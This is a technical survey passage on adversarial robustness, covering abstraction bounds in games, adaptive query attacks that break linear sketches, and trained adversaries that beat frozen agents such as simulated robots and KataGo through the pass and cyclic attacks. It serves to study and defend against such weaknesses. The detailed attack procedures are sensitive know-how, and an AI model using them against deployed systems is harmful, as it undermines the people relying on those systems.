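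Ishibashi, Abe and Iwasaki (2025), in *Approximate State Abstraction for Markov Games*, give bounds for two-player zero-sum Markov games. Let Q*(s, a, b) be the value of playing a against b in state s if both players follow minimax strategies afterwards. Two states may share a group only if, for every pair of actions,

|Q*(s₁, a, b) − Q*(s₂, a, b)| ≤ ε

The phrase "every pair" matters in the two-state example. The states look identical when the opponent plays l, so a comparison based only on play against that fixed opponent would put the difference at 0. But against r, L is worth −1 in one state and 1 in the other, so ε must be at least 2.

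Ishibashi and colleagues measure the damage by the duality gap, which adds up what the two players could gain by switching to best responses, in the worst starting state. If both players use the strategies from the merged game,

duality gap ≤ 12ε / (1 − γ)³

where γ is the discount factor. The proof builds up the error in stages. Merging distorts the estimated values by at most ε/(1 − γ), the same form as in the single-agent result. Best responses to the merged strategies can move the true values a further 2ε/(1 − γ)² from their minimax level. Together these errors are at most 3ε/(1 − γ)², and acting on values that are wrong by this much can cost each player twice the error divided by 1 − γ, or 6ε/(1 − γ)³. With two players, the total is 12ε/(1 − γ)³.

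For γ = 0.9, the bound is 12,000ε, which is far too loose to guide a design. Ishibashi and colleagues tried their method on Littman's soccer game, using a four-by-five grid with 760 states and payoffs of 1 or −1 for a goal. At ε = 0.2 the bound is 2,400, although no gap in this game can exceed 2. The number of groups fell almost linearly as ε rose, reaching one at ε = 2. The measured gap stayed close to that of the unmerged game for ε below about 0.6 and was much larger above that. At these higher values of ε, the players often repeated earlier moves without making progress, which made best responses easier to find.

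Checking the condition on Q* requires solving the full game first, as Ishibashi and colleagues did, which is the work abstraction is meant to avoid. Their alternative, comparing rewards and transition probabilities, doesn't require solving the game, but its bound grows with the number of states. For the soccer game, the bound is about 2.7 million times ε.

### Abstractions that programs learn

*Look-Ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubíček and Lisý, 2025) introduces LAMIR, a program that learns a model of the game and an abstraction from recorded play, then uses both to look ahead. For each public state (everything that both players can see), LAMIR sorts what each player might privately know into at most L groups. It groups situations by properties such as the legal moves, the player's past moves, or the current strategy from RNaD, another learning algorithm.

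With enough groups, LAMIR was less exploitable than RNaD after the same number of training games. The number of groups it needed depended more on the game than on the number of situations. In Oshi-Zumo, a bidding game with up to 625 private situations in one public state, five groups based on legal moves were enough to capture the game perfectly. Leduc's deck has only three ranks, so three groups should have been enough there, but LAMIR did worse with three than with five or six because its clustering failed to group the situations by rank.

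With 30 groups, each private situation in five-card Goofspiel had its own group, but LAMIR remained slightly exploitable, mainly because its model predicted some rewards wrongly. Grouping situations only by the strategy that RNaD recommended left LAMIR more exploitable than RNaD itself. Kubíček and Lisý attribute this partly to the strategy changing during training. Similar play under the current strategy is also weak evidence that two situations will need the same play against a different opponent, as the two-state example shows.

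In Goofspiel with 10, 13 and 15 cards, some decisions involve more than 10¹⁸ possible states. LAMIR used 20 groups and beat separately trained copies of RNaD in 54% to 80% of games, depending on the game and the grouping method. These opponents did not adapt to LAMIR, so the win rates don't measure its exploitability, which researchers can only estimate in games of this size. Small values of L can also make the agent forget what it knew earlier. When that happens, the standard guarantee that the solver reaches an equilibrium still holds in games like Goofspiel and Oshi-Zumo but may fail in others, including Stratego and Battleships.

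Li and Huang (2026), in *Abstraction Agent*, use a large language model to choose the distinctions. The model, GPT-5.5, reads the rules and proposes features, such as how easily the next card could overturn a strong hand. It then scores every hand on each feature, and a clustering algorithm sorts the hands into K groups. Li and Huang tested this on two Texas hold'em endgames with one shared card still to come. Their baseline groups hands by expected strength, meaning the average chance of winning against a uniformly random hand. The exploitability figures are fractions of the pot, and those for the language model are averages over ten runs:

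| Endgame | Number of groups, K | Language-model features | Expected strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 0.0437 | 0.0335 |
| First | 50 | 0.0142 | 0.0192 |
| First | 100 | 0.0036 | 0.0098 |
| Second | 20 | 0.1359 | 0.1088 |
| Second | 50 | 0.0483 | 0.0592 |
| Second | 100 | 0.0102 | 0.0256 |

Expected strength in effect scores a hand against a fixed opponent who never bets. It can merge a hand that is already good with one that will become very good or worthless on the next card, though the two call for different betting. With 20 groups, the language model's features did worse than expected strength, but with 100 they cut exploitability by about 62%, and all 20 runs beat the baseline. A method that measures both expected strength and how much a hand's strength varies with the next card had still lower exploitability, at 0.0053 and 0.0254 with 50 groups, but it needs a program to evaluate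 every hand, whereas the language model works from a description of the game. Two smaller language models did worse than expected strength on both endgames, even with 100 groups.

More groups helped at every step here, unlike in the Leduc results. But the clustering starts from scratch for each K, so the 100 groups do not subdivide the 20, and the theorem about refinement does not apply.

Li and Huang also invented a betting game, ROVER Trials, to check that the language model was not just recalling poker strategy. Each player secretly receives one of 125 vehicles, defined by engine power, grip and a favourite terrain, and the vehicle that travels farther wins. A vehicle built for sand and one built for ice can have the same expected distance, but once the terrain turns out to be sand, only a player with the sand vehicle should bet heavily. With 30 groups, grouping vehicles by the language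 model's features gave about a third less exploitability than grouping them by expected distance.

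## How many interactions does it take to break a fixed representation?

An opponent must find merged situations before it can exploit them, and for most agents nobody can calculate how long that search will take. In one simpler setting, theorists have come close to an exact count of the interactions needed. A fixed matrix, which serves as the representation, compresses each input from n numbers to k. A responder receives only those k numbers and estimates the input's length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The responder's rule for producing estimates is the policy. An attacker submits inputs and uses the estimates to search for inputs on which the responder is badly wrong. Each input and its estimate count as one query.

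### Linear sketches

Computer scientists call the k numbers a linear sketch. They use sketches to monitor data too large to store, such as internet traffic. When one entry of the input changes, the program only has to add a multiple of one column of the matrix to the sketch. It can also combine sketches from separate servers by adding them.

*The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (Woodruff and Zhou, 2026) opens with the simplest sketch, a single row of random plus and minus signs. For the input (3, 4), the signed sum is ±7 or ±1. Its square is 49 or 1, which averages to 25, the squared length of the input. Averaging over k independent rows makes the estimate more reliable. But an input whose signs all match those of a row makes that row's estimate far too high.

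Every matrix that compresses its input gives bad estimates for some inputs. Suppose k = 1,000 and n = 4,000, and the rows are perpendicular and equally long. The sketch depends only on the part of the input that lies in the row space, which has 1,000 dimensions. A random input has about a quarter of its squared length there, so multiplying the squared length of that part by four gives a good estimate of the total. The same estimate is four times too high for an input that lies entirely in the row space, and an input perpendicular to the row space has the same sketch as a list of zeros.

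These bad inputs are extremely hard to hit by accident. Ahmadian, Cohen and Stemmer (2025) explain in *The Cost of Compression* that the chance that a random matrix misjudges one given input by more than a fraction ε shrinks roughly as e^(−kε²). The chance of any such error on a list is at most the sum of the individual chances, so the list can contain almost e^(kε²) inputs before an error becomes likely. This holds only if whoever writes the list has not seen any of the responder's answers.

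Once the attacker can use earlier answers, the guarantee disappears. Woodruff and Zhou describe an attack on a responder that always reports the squared length of the sketch, suitably scaled. The attacker picks an input x with random entries of 1 and −1. It then asks about x, about each input eᵢ that has a 1 in place i and zeros elsewhere, and about each sum x + eᵢ. From the answers it calculates

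yᵢ = ½ · [answer(x + eᵢ) − answer(x) − answer(eᵢ)]

The vector y is a multiple of the part of x that lies in the matrix's row space, and would equal x if the matrix lost nothing. In the example with 4,000 coordinates, the attacker can calculate y after 8,001 queries, all of which it could have chosen in advance. The responder then overestimates the squared length of y by a factor of four.

Woodruff and Zhou prove that a number of queries proportional to k is enough to defeat this responder for any matrix. They also prove that an attacker cannot do much better, because a matrix of normally distributed random numbers stays accurate for a number of queries proportional to k, even if the attacker sees the whole sketch each time.

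### From polynomially many queries to about k²

A more careful responder could round its answers, add noise or use some other function of the sketch. Hardt and Woodruff (2012), in *How Robust are Linear Sketches to Adaptive Inputs?*, proved that no such function is safe. The number of queries their attack needs grows no faster than some fixed power of k. The result holds even when the responder only has to say whether an input is short (length at most 1) or long (length at least B), with either answer counted as correct for lengths in between.

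Their attacker draws random inputs and keeps the ones that the responder calls long. On average, these have slightly more of their length in the row space than other inputs do, because the responder can judge length only from the part of an input that lies there. A single input reveals little, so the attacker collects many and calculates the direction they have most in common. That direction lies almost entirely in the row space. The attacker then repeats the search among inputs perpendicular to it, in case the responder relies on only some of its rows.

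After at most k rounds, the attacker knows nearly all of the row space. It can then submit either the zero vector or an input that the matrix maps close to zero, and the responder cannot reliably tell them apart. The attack works even when k is only slightly smaller than n.

Hardt and Woodruff's attack uses inputs with arbitrary real entries, whereas many data streams consist of counts. Rounding the inputs would invalidate the proof, which relies on random inputs with no preferred direction. In *Lifting Linear Sketches*, Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues (2025) instead drew inputs from an integer version of the normal distribution. They showed that sketches of these inputs can stand in for sketches of continuous ones if the matrix is first expanded to four times as many rows, which can only help the responder. Polynomially many integer queries therefore break any sketch whose matrix has integer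 entries of moderate size. The size limit is needed because a matrix with enough digits could encode the entire input in the sketch.

Neither result gave a practical number of queries. Ahmadian and colleagues reduced the number to about k², but their conclusion is weaker. Either the responder makes many errors, or the attacker finds an input on which the best estimator for the kind of inputs used in the attack fails. The actual responder might use a different estimator and answer that input correctly.

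*No Escape from the Quadratic Barrier* (Cohen and Stemmer, 2026) shows that, for any matrix with n > 40k, about k² queries, up to a logarithmic factor, are enough for the attack even against a responder with unlimited computing power. The responder has access to the matrix, the attack algorithm, the full history and the distribution of the next input, and it can change its answering rule after every query. It receives only a sketch of the current input.

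With probability at least 0.9, the attacker ends with a batch of queries whose size is proportional to k and for which close to half the answers are wrong. No attacker could force an error rate much above half on a task with two possible answers, because the responder could choose each answer by tossing a coin.

### How accurate answers guide the attacker

In each query of Cohen and Stemmer's attack, one coordinate carries a signal w, a number close to 1, and another 40k coordinates carry random noise whose total length hardly varies. The length of the input therefore depends almost entirely on w. The responder only has to say whether w is low (at most 1) or high (at least 1 + α), where α sets how accurate the responder must be.

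Because the matrix compresses so many coordinates into k numbers, there is usually a pattern of noise, which we can call the mimic pattern, that changes the sketch exactly as a higher signal would. At the start, the attacker spreads the noise evenly over all directions, so the noise contains very little of this pattern and the responder can answer well. The attacker wants to add more of the pattern but cannot calculate it because it does not know the matrix.

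The responder's correct answers supply the missing information. A responder that is usually right has to answer "high" more often when the sketch suggests a high signal, and it cannot tell whether the signal or the mimic pattern caused this. It therefore tends to answer "high" when the noise contains slightly more of the pattern than average. The attacker generated the noise, so it can add up the noise from the "high" queries and subtract the noise from the "low" ones. Most of the noise cancels, but the mimic pattern accumulates. The attacker then strengthens the noise in the direction of this total, weakens it in other directions to keep its length the same, and starts another round.

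The responder could hide the pattern by ignoring the sketch, but it would then make many errors. The attacker checks for errors after every round and stops once it finds enough. If the responder keeps answering well, the noise contains more and more of the mimic pattern, until low and high signals produce overlapping sketches that no rule can separate.

The figure of k² is easiest to derive in Ahmadian and colleagues' version, which has a single round. After r queries, the running total of the noise has a length of about √r, because most of it cancels. The error that this total would cause in the best estimate grows faster, in proportion to r/k. Scaled back to length 1, the total causes an error of about

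(r/k) / √r = √r / k

For k = 1,000, this is about 0.1 after 10,000 queries and 1 after a million.

A responder can slow the attacker by letting its answers depend on irrelevant features of the sketch, so that other patterns accumulate alongside the mimic pattern. Cohen and Stemmer deal with this by adjusting the noise over roughly k rounds of roughly k queries each. If the responder bases its answers only on the best available estimate of w, the number of rounds falls to about log k, even if the responder adds random noise to that estimate, rounds it or clips it.

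### How long the defences last

One defence is to use each piece of randomness only once. The designer splits the k rows of the matrix into blocks and answers each query from a new block. A rough estimate needs only a few rows, so the blocks last for about k queries.

A representation withstands many more interactions when its randomness is hidden. *Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms via Differential Privacy* (2020) introduced this defence, which borrows from differential privacy, a method of publishing statistics with enough noise that nobody can learn much about any one person. Here the noise hides the random blocks instead of people. Every block estimates the length of every input, and the responder reports a noisy median, so no single block has much influence on an answer.

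*Adversarially Robust Dense-Sparse Tradeoffs via Heavy-Hitters* (2024) states that handling Q adaptive queries takes about √Q blocks. The number of blocks grows only as the square root because the small amounts of information that separate answers reveal partly cancel. A matrix with k rows has about k blocks, so the defence lasts for about k² queries. Cohen and Stemmer's attack shows that no other answering rule or matrix can last substantially longer.

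For k = 1,000 and answers that only need to be roughly right, the counts are:

| How the attacker chooses inputs | How the responder answers | Approximate number of queries it can withstand |
|---|---|---|
| In advance | Ordinary estimate | 10¹⁰⁸ (e^(kε²) with ε = 0.5) |
| Adaptively | Ordinary estimate | 1,000 |
| Adaptively | A new block for each query | 1,000 |
| Adaptively | Noisy median of all blocks | 1,000,000 |
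| Adaptively | Any rule at all | No more than about 1,000,000 |

These figures ignore constants and logarithms, which can change them substantially. For example, the attack on the ordinary estimate described above took about 8,000 queries, not 1,000. Even so, the growth rates show that enlarging the sketch helps little. An attacker making 100 queries a second would reach a million in less than three hours. To withstand a billion queries, a sketch would need about 32,000 numbers.

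Noise also reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs. Ahmadian and colleagues attacked sketches with k = 100, 250 and 1,000, using responders that added different amounts of random noise to a squared length of about 2. The responders with little or no noise were more accurate at first, but their errors grew faster as the attack went on. For k = 1,000, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 raises the typical error on ordinary inputs from about 0.03 to 0.10.

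An attacker needs fewer queries when users demand more accurate answers. Cohen and Stemmer's count is roughly k + α²k² queries, ignoring constants and logarithms. With k = 1,000, that makes 11,000 queries if answers must be within 10% and about 2,000 if they must be within 3%. The noisy median guarantees fewer queries than this limit allows. At 10% accuracy, each block needs about 100 rows, which leaves ten blocks and a guarantee of about 10² = 100 queries.

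Responders can do better if they keep information from earlier queries. *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams* (Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents one that does this while the matrix stays fixed. When k is about 1/α², it withstands about as many queries as the attack requires, so neither the responder nor the attack can be improved much in that case.

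### Replacing the sketch during use

All these attacks exploit the designer's making the random choices for the matrix only once, at the start. Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams*, avoided the limit by starting new sketches while the data were still arriving. Their program tracks a list of numbers through a long series of increases and decreases, and must report the sum of the numbers' squares after each change.

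The difficulty is that a new sketch contains nothing about earlier data. Let z be the data that arrived before the new sketch started and q the data that arrived afterwards. The old sketch gives the length of z and the new one gives the length of q, but the program needs

‖z + q‖² = ‖z‖² + 2⟨z, q⟩ + ‖q‖²

If z and q are nearly at right angles, the middle term is negligible and the program can add the two estimates. If the middle term is large, q must overlap with z, so the program can get information about z from q. It uses the old sketch to check which case applies. Combining several sketches in this way exposes each one to only a few adaptive queries.

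The memory this takes grows only as a power of log n, even for streams whose length is polynomial in n. A linear sketch would need memory roughly proportional to n to be equally safe. In their later paper, Gribelyuk and colleagues reduced the memory to nearly what the task requires when there is no adversary.

Replacement is not always possible, however. Hardt and Woodruff point out that nobody can compute a new sketch of an input when only its old sketch remains. They also mention a ship's radar that has to keep the same matrix between attacks for efficiency. Cohen and Stemmer add that programs like those Gribelyuk and colleagues built follow one stream from beginning to end, so they do not provide a common representation for inputs that different people store separately.

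### What the result implies for frozen agents

Cohen and Stemmer apply their theorem to a predictor that engineers keep refitting on top of a fixed linear compression. Each refit can restore accuracy on the current inputs, but the accurate answers help the attacker find inputs for which the compression has discarded the information needed to answer correctly. Changing the prediction rule can therefore delay failure to about k² queries at best, but cannot prevent it.

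The errors at the end of the attack can be policy failures, where the responder gets inputs wrong that a better rule would have handled. But if the responder stays accurate whenever some rule could be, the attacker ends up with a distribution of inputs on which every rule makes many errors, which is a representation failure.

The theorem applies only if the attacker can vary more than 40k coordinates. If the inputs can differ only in a known set of k coordinates, a suitable matrix gives the responder k independent equations for k unknowns. The responder can then recover the input exactly and answer with its true length, so the attacker learns nothing about the matrix. Between k and 40k coordinates, the theorem does not establish whether the responder is safe.

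The attacker in the theorem can also submit any numbers and gets an answer every time. An opponent in a game can only create situations that the rules allow, and it sees the agent's moves, not its estimates. It may need far more than k² interactions, or may never reach the situations that the representation fails to distinguish.

Most learned representations are also nonlinear, a case Cohen and Stemmer leave open. Ahmadian and colleagues note that many attacks on image classifiers work in a similar way, by adding up small random changes that push the output in one direction. They suggest that the classifiers' linear parts may explain some of this weakness. A similar limit is therefore plausible for neural networks, but nobody has proved one, and the evidence on pretrained encoders is experimental.

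## What happened when adversaries were trained against frozen game-playing agents?

No theorem gives the number of interactions that a neural network can withstand, so researchers have attacked trained agents directly. They freeze an agent, train a new player against it, and compare how the agent performs against that player with how it performs against ordinary opponents. Freezing the agent makes the new player's task easier, because playing against a fixed opponent is an ordinary Markov decision process.

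### Grid soccer, 1994

Littman ran an early experiment of this kind with grid soccer. Both players choose a move at the same time, and the program carries out the moves in random order. A player who tries to enter the other's square stays put and loses the ball, so a good defender stands where the attacker wants to go.

Littman compared two learning methods. Q-learning stores its estimate for action a in state s as Q(s, a). After an action that earns reward r and leads to state s′, it updates the estimate:

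Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)]

α is the weight given to new evidence and γ is the discount factor. The formula does not include the opponent's action. The trained agent takes the action with the highest estimate, so its policy is deterministic.

Minimax-Q, which Littman introduced, keeps a separate estimate for each combination of the agent's action a and the opponent's action b:

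Q(s, a, b) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a, b) + α · [r + γ · V(s′)]

V(s′) = max over π of min over b′ of Σ_a′ π(a′) · Q(s′, a′, b′)

π is a set of probabilities over the agent's actions, so V(s′) is the most the agent can guarantee from the next state by mixing its actions. The program finds that mix by linear programming after every move. In Rock-Paper-Scissors+, where training against a fixed opponent gave only three zeros, minimax-Q could learn all nine payoffs and calculate the safe mix from them.

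Each method trained one soccer agent against a random player and another against a second learner of the same kind, for a million steps each. Littman then froze the four policies and used Q-learning to train a challenger against each. The table gives the percentage of completed games that each frozen policy won:

| Learning method | Training opponent | Against a random player | Against a hand-written program | Against its own challenger |
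|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Random player | 99.4 | 26.1 | 0.0 |
| Q-learning | Another Q-learner | 99.5 | 76.3 | 0.0 |
| Minimax-Q | Random player | 99.3 | 48.1 | 35.0 |
| Minimax-Q | Another minimax-Q learner | 99.3 | 53.7 | 37.5 |

Judged only by results against the two stock opponents, the second Q-learning policy looks like the best of the four. Littman determined that it had found a perfect defence against the hand-written program by luck. It never scored against its challenger, however.

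These are failures of the policies, because all four had access to the whole state of the game, which is enough information to break even against any opponent. The Q-learning agents could not break even because they learn only deterministic policies, which a clever defender can block. The minimax-Q agents should have reached 50%, and Littman attributed their shortfall to too little training.

Littman later discussed two criticisms of this design in *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*. The first was that freezing the agent is artificial, since an agent that keeps learning can correct a habit once an opponent starts to exploit it. Littman granted that freezing is awkward but still thought it reasonable to want a learning method to produce a good policy that no longer learns. The second was that an uncooperative training opponent can keep the learner in a small part of the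 game, so that it plays very badly elsewhere once frozen.

### Simulated robots, 2019

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) carried out similar attacks on deep neural networks. The victim networks controlled simulated robots in four games: a soccer penalty shootout, a game in which a runner has to get past a blocker, and two versions of sumo wrestling, one with humanoid robots and one with four-legged ones. An earlier project had trained them by self-play, against old versions of their opponents, for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps.

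Each adversary trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the number used to train its victim. This took about eight hours on four processor cores. The adversary could sample the victim's actions without limit but could not inspect the victim's network. It received a reward only at the end of each game, based on whether it won.

In the runner-and-blocker game, a normal blocker won 47% of games, while the adversarial blocker won 86% without ever standing up. It dropped to the ground in a contorted pose, and the runner fell over without being touched. In humanoid sumo, where a player who falls loses, the adversary knelt in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against the other two victims, the adversary won 62% and 45% of games, fewer than the best normal opponents won.

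Gleave and colleagues also tried opponents that moved at random or not at all, to test whether any strange behaviour would confuse an agent that had only faced competent opponents. These opponents won less than 1% of games in sumo and in the runner-and-blocker game, but up to half in the penalty shootout. So in most of the games, strange behaviour alone was not enough to win, and the adversary had to find particular poses.

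Gleave and colleagues next hid the opponent from the runner by replacing the blocker's position in the runner's input with a typical starting position. This hurt the runner against a normal blocker, whose share of wins rose from 47% to 78%. But against the adversarial blocker, the runner went from losing 86% of games to winning 99%. The adversary had won by controlling the part of the input that showed its pose, which the trained runner, unlike an ideal reasoner, could not ignore when it was no help.

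If so, adversaries should do better when they control more of what the victim sees. The sumo results fit this, since the adversary did much worse with four-legged robots, whose joint positions are described by 15 numbers, than with humanoids, whose joint positions are described by 24. But four legs presumably also make a robot harder to topple, so the comparison is only weak evidence that the number of inputs matters.

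Gleave and colleagues also recorded the activations (the outputs of a network's internal units) in the victims' two hidden layers, 128 numbers in all. They fitted a statistical model to the activations that a normal opponent caused, then measured how probable the activations caused by other opponents were under that model. The adversaries caused the least probable activations. Those caused by random opponents were almost as improbable, but random opponents rarely won in three of the four games, so unusual activations alone do not explain the attack.

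It is harder to say whether the runner failed because of its policy or its representation. Its observations contained everything it needed, since it won easily once the blocker's pose was hidden. But hiding the pose changes the network's input, and therefore its representation too. With the pose visible, the hidden layers may have held the information the runner needed to keep its balance, and the last step, from representation to action, may have misused it. Or the pose may have disturbed the hidden layers so much that the information was lost. Freezing those layers and retraining only the last step would help distinguish these two explanations. Gleave and colleagues instead retrained the victims' entire networks, which stopped the original adversary but not new ones.

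### Training an adversary against KataGo

The robots were not especially good at their games, which left open whether a much stronger agent would have such weaknesses. Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo, a Go program that was already far stronger than any human. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. A connected group of stones is captured when the opponent fills its last liberty, the last empty point next to it.

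KataGo's neural network suggests moves for a given position and estimates each player's chance of winning. A search procedure then follows promising sequences of moves and runs the network on the positions they lead to. The number of visits measures how much KataGo searches before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays like a weak professional when it doesn't search, and better than any human from about 128 visits.

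The adversary also combined a network with search, but differed from KataGo in three ways:

- **Training games.** KataGo learned by playing itself. The adversary played against a frozen KataGo and learned only from its own turns, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.
- **Predicted replies.** A program that searches normally assumes that its opponent would choose moves as it does. The adversary's search asked KataGo's own network what KataGo would play. This ignored KataGo's search, but a version that reran the search at every reply cost far more computation.
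- **Order of opponents.** The adversary started with random weights and would have lost nearly every game against KataGo at full strength. It therefore began with early versions of KataGo's network and moved on to a stronger one each time its win rate passed a threshold. In the longer of the two training runs, it then faced the final network with more and more search.

The adversary's network was also small. Evaluating one position took about a fiftieth of the computation that KataGo's network needed.

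### The pass attack

A game of Go ends when both players pass. The first adversary claimed one corner and left scattered stones in KataGo's much larger area. KataGo, playing without search, passed while those stones were still on the board. The adversary then passed too and won, because under the computer rules in use, an area counts for a player only if it contains no enemy stones. Human players normally agree to remove such stones as dead, but KataGo had trained under these computer rules, and Wang and colleagues had switched off its optional features for human-style play.

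This adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo without search. Training it took 20.4 days of computing on one V100 graphics processor, 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's network estimated KataGo's chance of winning at above 99.5% after KataGo's last move, but its true win rate was 1.2%.

The attack's success depended on how KataGo used its network. With 16 visits of search, the same network lost only 8% of games, even to the version of the adversary that modelled the search. When Wang and colleagues added a rule that forbade KataGo to pass until its only remaining moves were inside its own secure territory, the adversary lost every game. Both changes affected only how KataGo chose moves, not the network's weights, so this was mainly a policy failure. However, the rule reads the board directly, so it may use information that the network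 did not represent.

### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues then trained a second adversary against KataGo with the passing rule in place. This adversary found a different weakness. It builds a small group that looks doomed, and KataGo surrounds the group with stones that form a ring. The adversary slowly surrounds the ring and captures it.

In one game that a Go expert on the team analysed, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90% before move 10. The adversary started the inner group at move 20 and began surrounding the ring at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved its stones with moves that a player with a few months' experience might have found. In many games, KataGo's estimate stayed above 99% until about a move before the capture.

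The passing rule was not the cause, because the adversary did equally well once Wang and colleagues removed it:

| KataGo's search before each move | Games won by the adversary | Games played |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

The last two percentages each come from only 50 games, so they could be off by ten points or more. Still, the adversary won most games against a program that would need over an hour per move on a high-end home computer. The adversary used 600 visits, and giving it more visits did not help.

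More search made KataGo harder to beat. The Go expert picked ten positions in which KataGo, with 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. But those games came from an earlier version of the adversary, and the finished version set traps that required KataGo to look further ahead. In its wins against KataGo with 10 million visits, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to win, compared with 6.4 in games with less search. Wang and colleagues also gave KataGo a billion visits in five positions from games it had lost with a million, and it chose a losing move in all five.

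This attack took much more training than the first. It used 2,223 V100 days, or 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, and about a million games. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's compute, won 94% of games against the patched program at 4,096 visits.

The adversary was still weak at Go. A novice on the team beat it, and it ranked at about beginner level on a public Go server after more than 2,300 games. KataGo beats professionals, the adversary beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the adversary. Go programs are usually compared on a single scale of playing strength, which cannot represent such a loop.

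### Other programs and human attackers

Because an attacker may not have a copy of its target, Wang and colleagues also tried the adversary, without further training, on two other programs playing at superhuman strength. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but the best humans almost never beat these programs, and the adversary was still using KataGo's network to predict their replies.

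The idea behind the attack transferred to other Go programs better than the trained adversary. After studying the game records, the team's Go expert used the attack without computer help and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program that was then the strongest available on the same server. The expert also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, which would normally make a professional who received it almost certain to win. Other people have since beaten several more Go programs in the same way. Once the attacker had discovered the weakness through extensive access to one frozen agent, exploiting it in other agents therefore took very little access to them.

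### What does KataGo's network compute for a ring?

Posting as lightvector in the Go forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, KataGo's creator, David Wu, suggested that the network may have learned to judge whether a group is safe by something like moving along the stones in every direction and adding up the liberties until it reaches the ends of the group. A large ring has no ends, so the network would count the same liberties repeatedly. If a ring has four liberties, three laps would give a count of twelve. Wu estimated that the method works for more than 99.9% of the positions in natural games, so there was little pressure during training to replace it.

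If Wu is right, the cyclic weakness is a representation failure caused by merging. A ring whose four liberties are counted three times would look the same in the network's summary as a group with twelve liberties, although only the ring needs urgent help. No policy with only this count could treat both correctly. This failure would also explain why search helps so slowly. Search relies on the network to evaluate the positions it reaches, and the network would make the same mistake in all of them until search reaches the capture.

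However, Wu called the account an oversimplification. In a later interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu said that people are not entirely sure why networks make this mistake. Wu also described a faulty shortcut for judging eyes, the enclosed empty points that protect a group from capture. The shortcut checks who holds the corners around a point, which usually works but can fail when the group forms a ring.

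Wang and colleagues looked for the error inside the network by comparing pairs of nearly identical positions. In one pair from a real game, changing the colour of a single stone broke the ring. This hardly affected the score and did not change the best moves or the safety of any group, yet many versions of KataGo gave the two positions very different evaluations. The activations differed most clearly in a few channels (grids with one value for each point on the board) of layer 26, out of about 40 layers. The same channels stood out in two other pairs, but not in a control pair where the ring was already broken and the change made no difference. They also changed in a version of KataGo that had trained on ring positions.

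These comparisons show that the network's internal summary registers whether a ring is present, so a new policy using the same summary could at least treat rings more cautiously. But KataGo needs to detect whether a particular ring is about to be captured, and the comparisons do not settle whether the summary contains that information. The difference in the channels was fainter in the pair where the ring was safe, which may mean the summary contains some of it, but that is only one example. As with the robots, the direct test would be to retrain only the last parts of the network. Wang and colleagues compared whole networks instead, so the evidence suggests a representation failure without establishing one.

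The vulnerability is not limited to convolutional networks, the type used by KataGo and other affected programs, in which each layer mostly combines information from neighbouring points. The attack's project website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes a Go program built on a vision transformer, whose layers do not combine information this way. The program played just below superhuman strength and was also vulnerable to the original cyclic attack. The shared training method, in which large rings seldom appear, is therefore a more likely cause than the convolutional design alone.

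### Go in 2026

KataGo's developers have since trained it on ring positions, but *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that new cyclic attacks still beat it. In ordinary play, even the best humans need a head start against KataGo. The Korea Times reported that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 in a three-game match in July 2026. Shin had a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points, and had studied KataGo for months.

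Shin had also practised against a program of similar strength, at first losing every game even with two extra stones, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Shin Jin-seo targets two wins in landmark Go showdown against KataGo*. In the first game, KataGo played an unusual second move. Shin thought the move lost it about a point, but told the journalist Son Min-ho that it made the past month's preparation useless. In the second game, Shin played through a known sequence of more than 50 moves without a mistake, which settled a quarter of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. Shin won that game by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5.

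The match illustrates how a person can prepare for a program, but it was not a controlled test of adaptation. It had only three games, and nobody of equal skill played KataGo under the same conditions without preparing. The time limits also differed. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* reported that Shin had five hours a game and KataGo had 20 seconds a move. Afterwards, Shin was not confident that he could beat KataGo consistently, even with two stones.

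Shin also won without relying on a blind spot like the one Wang and colleagues had found. He said before the match that clever moves no longer lure AI programs into mistakes, and he planned to avoid fights and protect his early lead. Shin, the world's best player, needed a two-stone head start to win this way, whereas the Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team could give an earlier version of KataGo nine stones and still win with the cyclic attack.

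## How can the weakness be found before deployment?

Suppose a frozen agent plays 300 test games against one opponent and loses none. If it had a 1% chance of losing each game, it would go unbeaten with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The developers can therefore be 95% confident that the agent loses less than about 1% of its games against that opponent. This bound does not cover an opponent trained later, and playing more games would only tighten it for the same opponent. Adding more test opponents helps only if later opponents resemble them, and an adversary that trains against the agent searches for weaknesses that those opponents missed.

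Tournament results in poker can be a poor guide to exploitability. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, calculated the exact exploitability of programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition. The game was two-player limit Texas hold'em, in which the rules fix the bet sizes. The figures are in thousandths of a big blind per hand:

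| Program | Result against Rockhopper | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean.IRO | −3 | 135 |
| GGValuta | −7 | 237 |
| Rockhopper | – | 300 |
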